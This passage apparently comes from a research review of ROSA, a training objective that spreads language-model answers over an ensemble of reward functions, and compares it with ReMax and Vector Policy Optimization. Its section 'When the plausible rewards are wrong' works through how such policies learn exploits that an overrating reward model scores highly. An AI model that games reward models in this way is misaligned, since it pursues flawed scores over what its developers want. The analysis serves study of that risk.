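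Once the rewards are known, the best ReMax policy can again choose a single action every time. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) gives the corresponding result for continuous actions. If ROSA's distribution over reward functions represents ignorance, it should likewise narrow as developers collect more preferences, making the outputs less varied. The variety remains if the distribution represents lasting differences of taste.

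Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on games and did not train language models. In Craftax, an exploration game, ReMax reached 11.87% of the maximum reward without any bonus for randomness. Comparable methods reached 11.85% with such a bonus and 9.31% without it.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, apply a similar objective to rewards with several components, such as one score for each test that a program must pass. They draw random weightings of the components and score a set of answers by its best answer under each weighting. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this is a special case of ROSA's objective. A practical difference is that the model writes its three answers one after another in a single response, so it can take the earlier ones into account.

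On the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue, the best of 30 answers had an average reward of 0.83 with Vector Policy Optimization and 0.73 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Vector Policy Optimization's answers also differed much more in which reward components they satisfied. On a set of programming problems, however, ordinary reinforcement learning solved more with one attempt, and Vector Policy Optimization solved more only when the model had more attempts.

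### When the plausible rewards are wrong

ROSA spreads answers over every reward function in ρ, including the wrong ones. Suppose three reward models all score an ordinary answer at 1. Two of them score an exploit at 0, and the third overrates it at 2. The exploit's average score is 0.67, so a policy that maximizes the average score never gives it, and neither does one that maximizes the minimum score. With two samples and no KL penalty, ROSA's best policy gives the exploit a third of the time. If the third model scores the exploit at 10, ROSA's best policy gives it 82% of the time, while the policy that maximizes the average always gives it and the one that maximizes the minimum still never does.

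ROSA may keep exploits along with good unusual answers, which is the reverse of the risk that Zhai and colleagues raised about pessimism. ROSA is optimistic because one high score is enough to earn credit. Its proofs assume rewards of 0 or 1, so they don't cover reward models that can overrate a response without limit. Putting the reward models' scores on a common scale would reduce the damage from a score of 10, but a policy could still learn any exploit that one model ranks first.

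ROSA does not protect against errors that all the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors with certain habits of length and format. If every reward model overrates the same answer enough to rank it first, the objective has the same optimum as training on a single reward, and the policy converges on that answer. In the crane example, if every reward model wrongly gave 1 only to a description of a heron, ROSA's policy would always describe a heron.

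The only evidence in these papers from learned reward models concerns a milder form of the same problem. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, using five scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The five scores rose and fell almost together, so they behaved like a single reward. The best of k answers was no better than with ordinary training on one reward, and sometimes worse, although it improved the most as k increased. An ensemble whose members agree this closely would give ROSA little reward uncertainty to use.

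Too much disagreement between reward models could also be a problem if it comes only from random seeds. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models from different pretraining runs often picked different summaries. ROSA would treat such differences as a reason for variety, whatever their source. That may be harmless if the summaries are about equally good, and users who want several versions would welcome the variety.

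### From checkable answers to open-ended writing

The language-model experiments on ROSA used mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers could write reward functions that were right about quality by construction, or wrong in a known proportion. Short stories have no known answer to check against, so applying ROSA to them would require a set of reward functions that favour different good stories. The obvious source is learned reward models, which make errors.

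In this theory, the number of reward functions can also limit variety. If each reward function gives 1 to a single answer and 0 to the rest, the best policy gives at most as many different answers as there are reward functions, so five reward models would support at most five stories per prompt. The limit is not strict in practice, because actual reward models give partial scores to many stories and a KL penalty would preserve some of the reference policy's spread.

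A Bayesian reward model could supply many more reward functions. Each draw from its distribution over the scoring layer's weights gives a complete reward function, and ROSA needs only such draws to estimate its gradient. Developers could also train reward models on the preferences of different groups of readers, so that differences between the models' scores would reflect real differences in taste. GX-Chen and colleagues tested neither option, and their paper includes no experiment with reward models trained on human preferences. Such an experiment would need to compare ROSA with optimizing the mean reward, WCO and UWO on the same ensemble, and to measure how many of the different answers readers would want.
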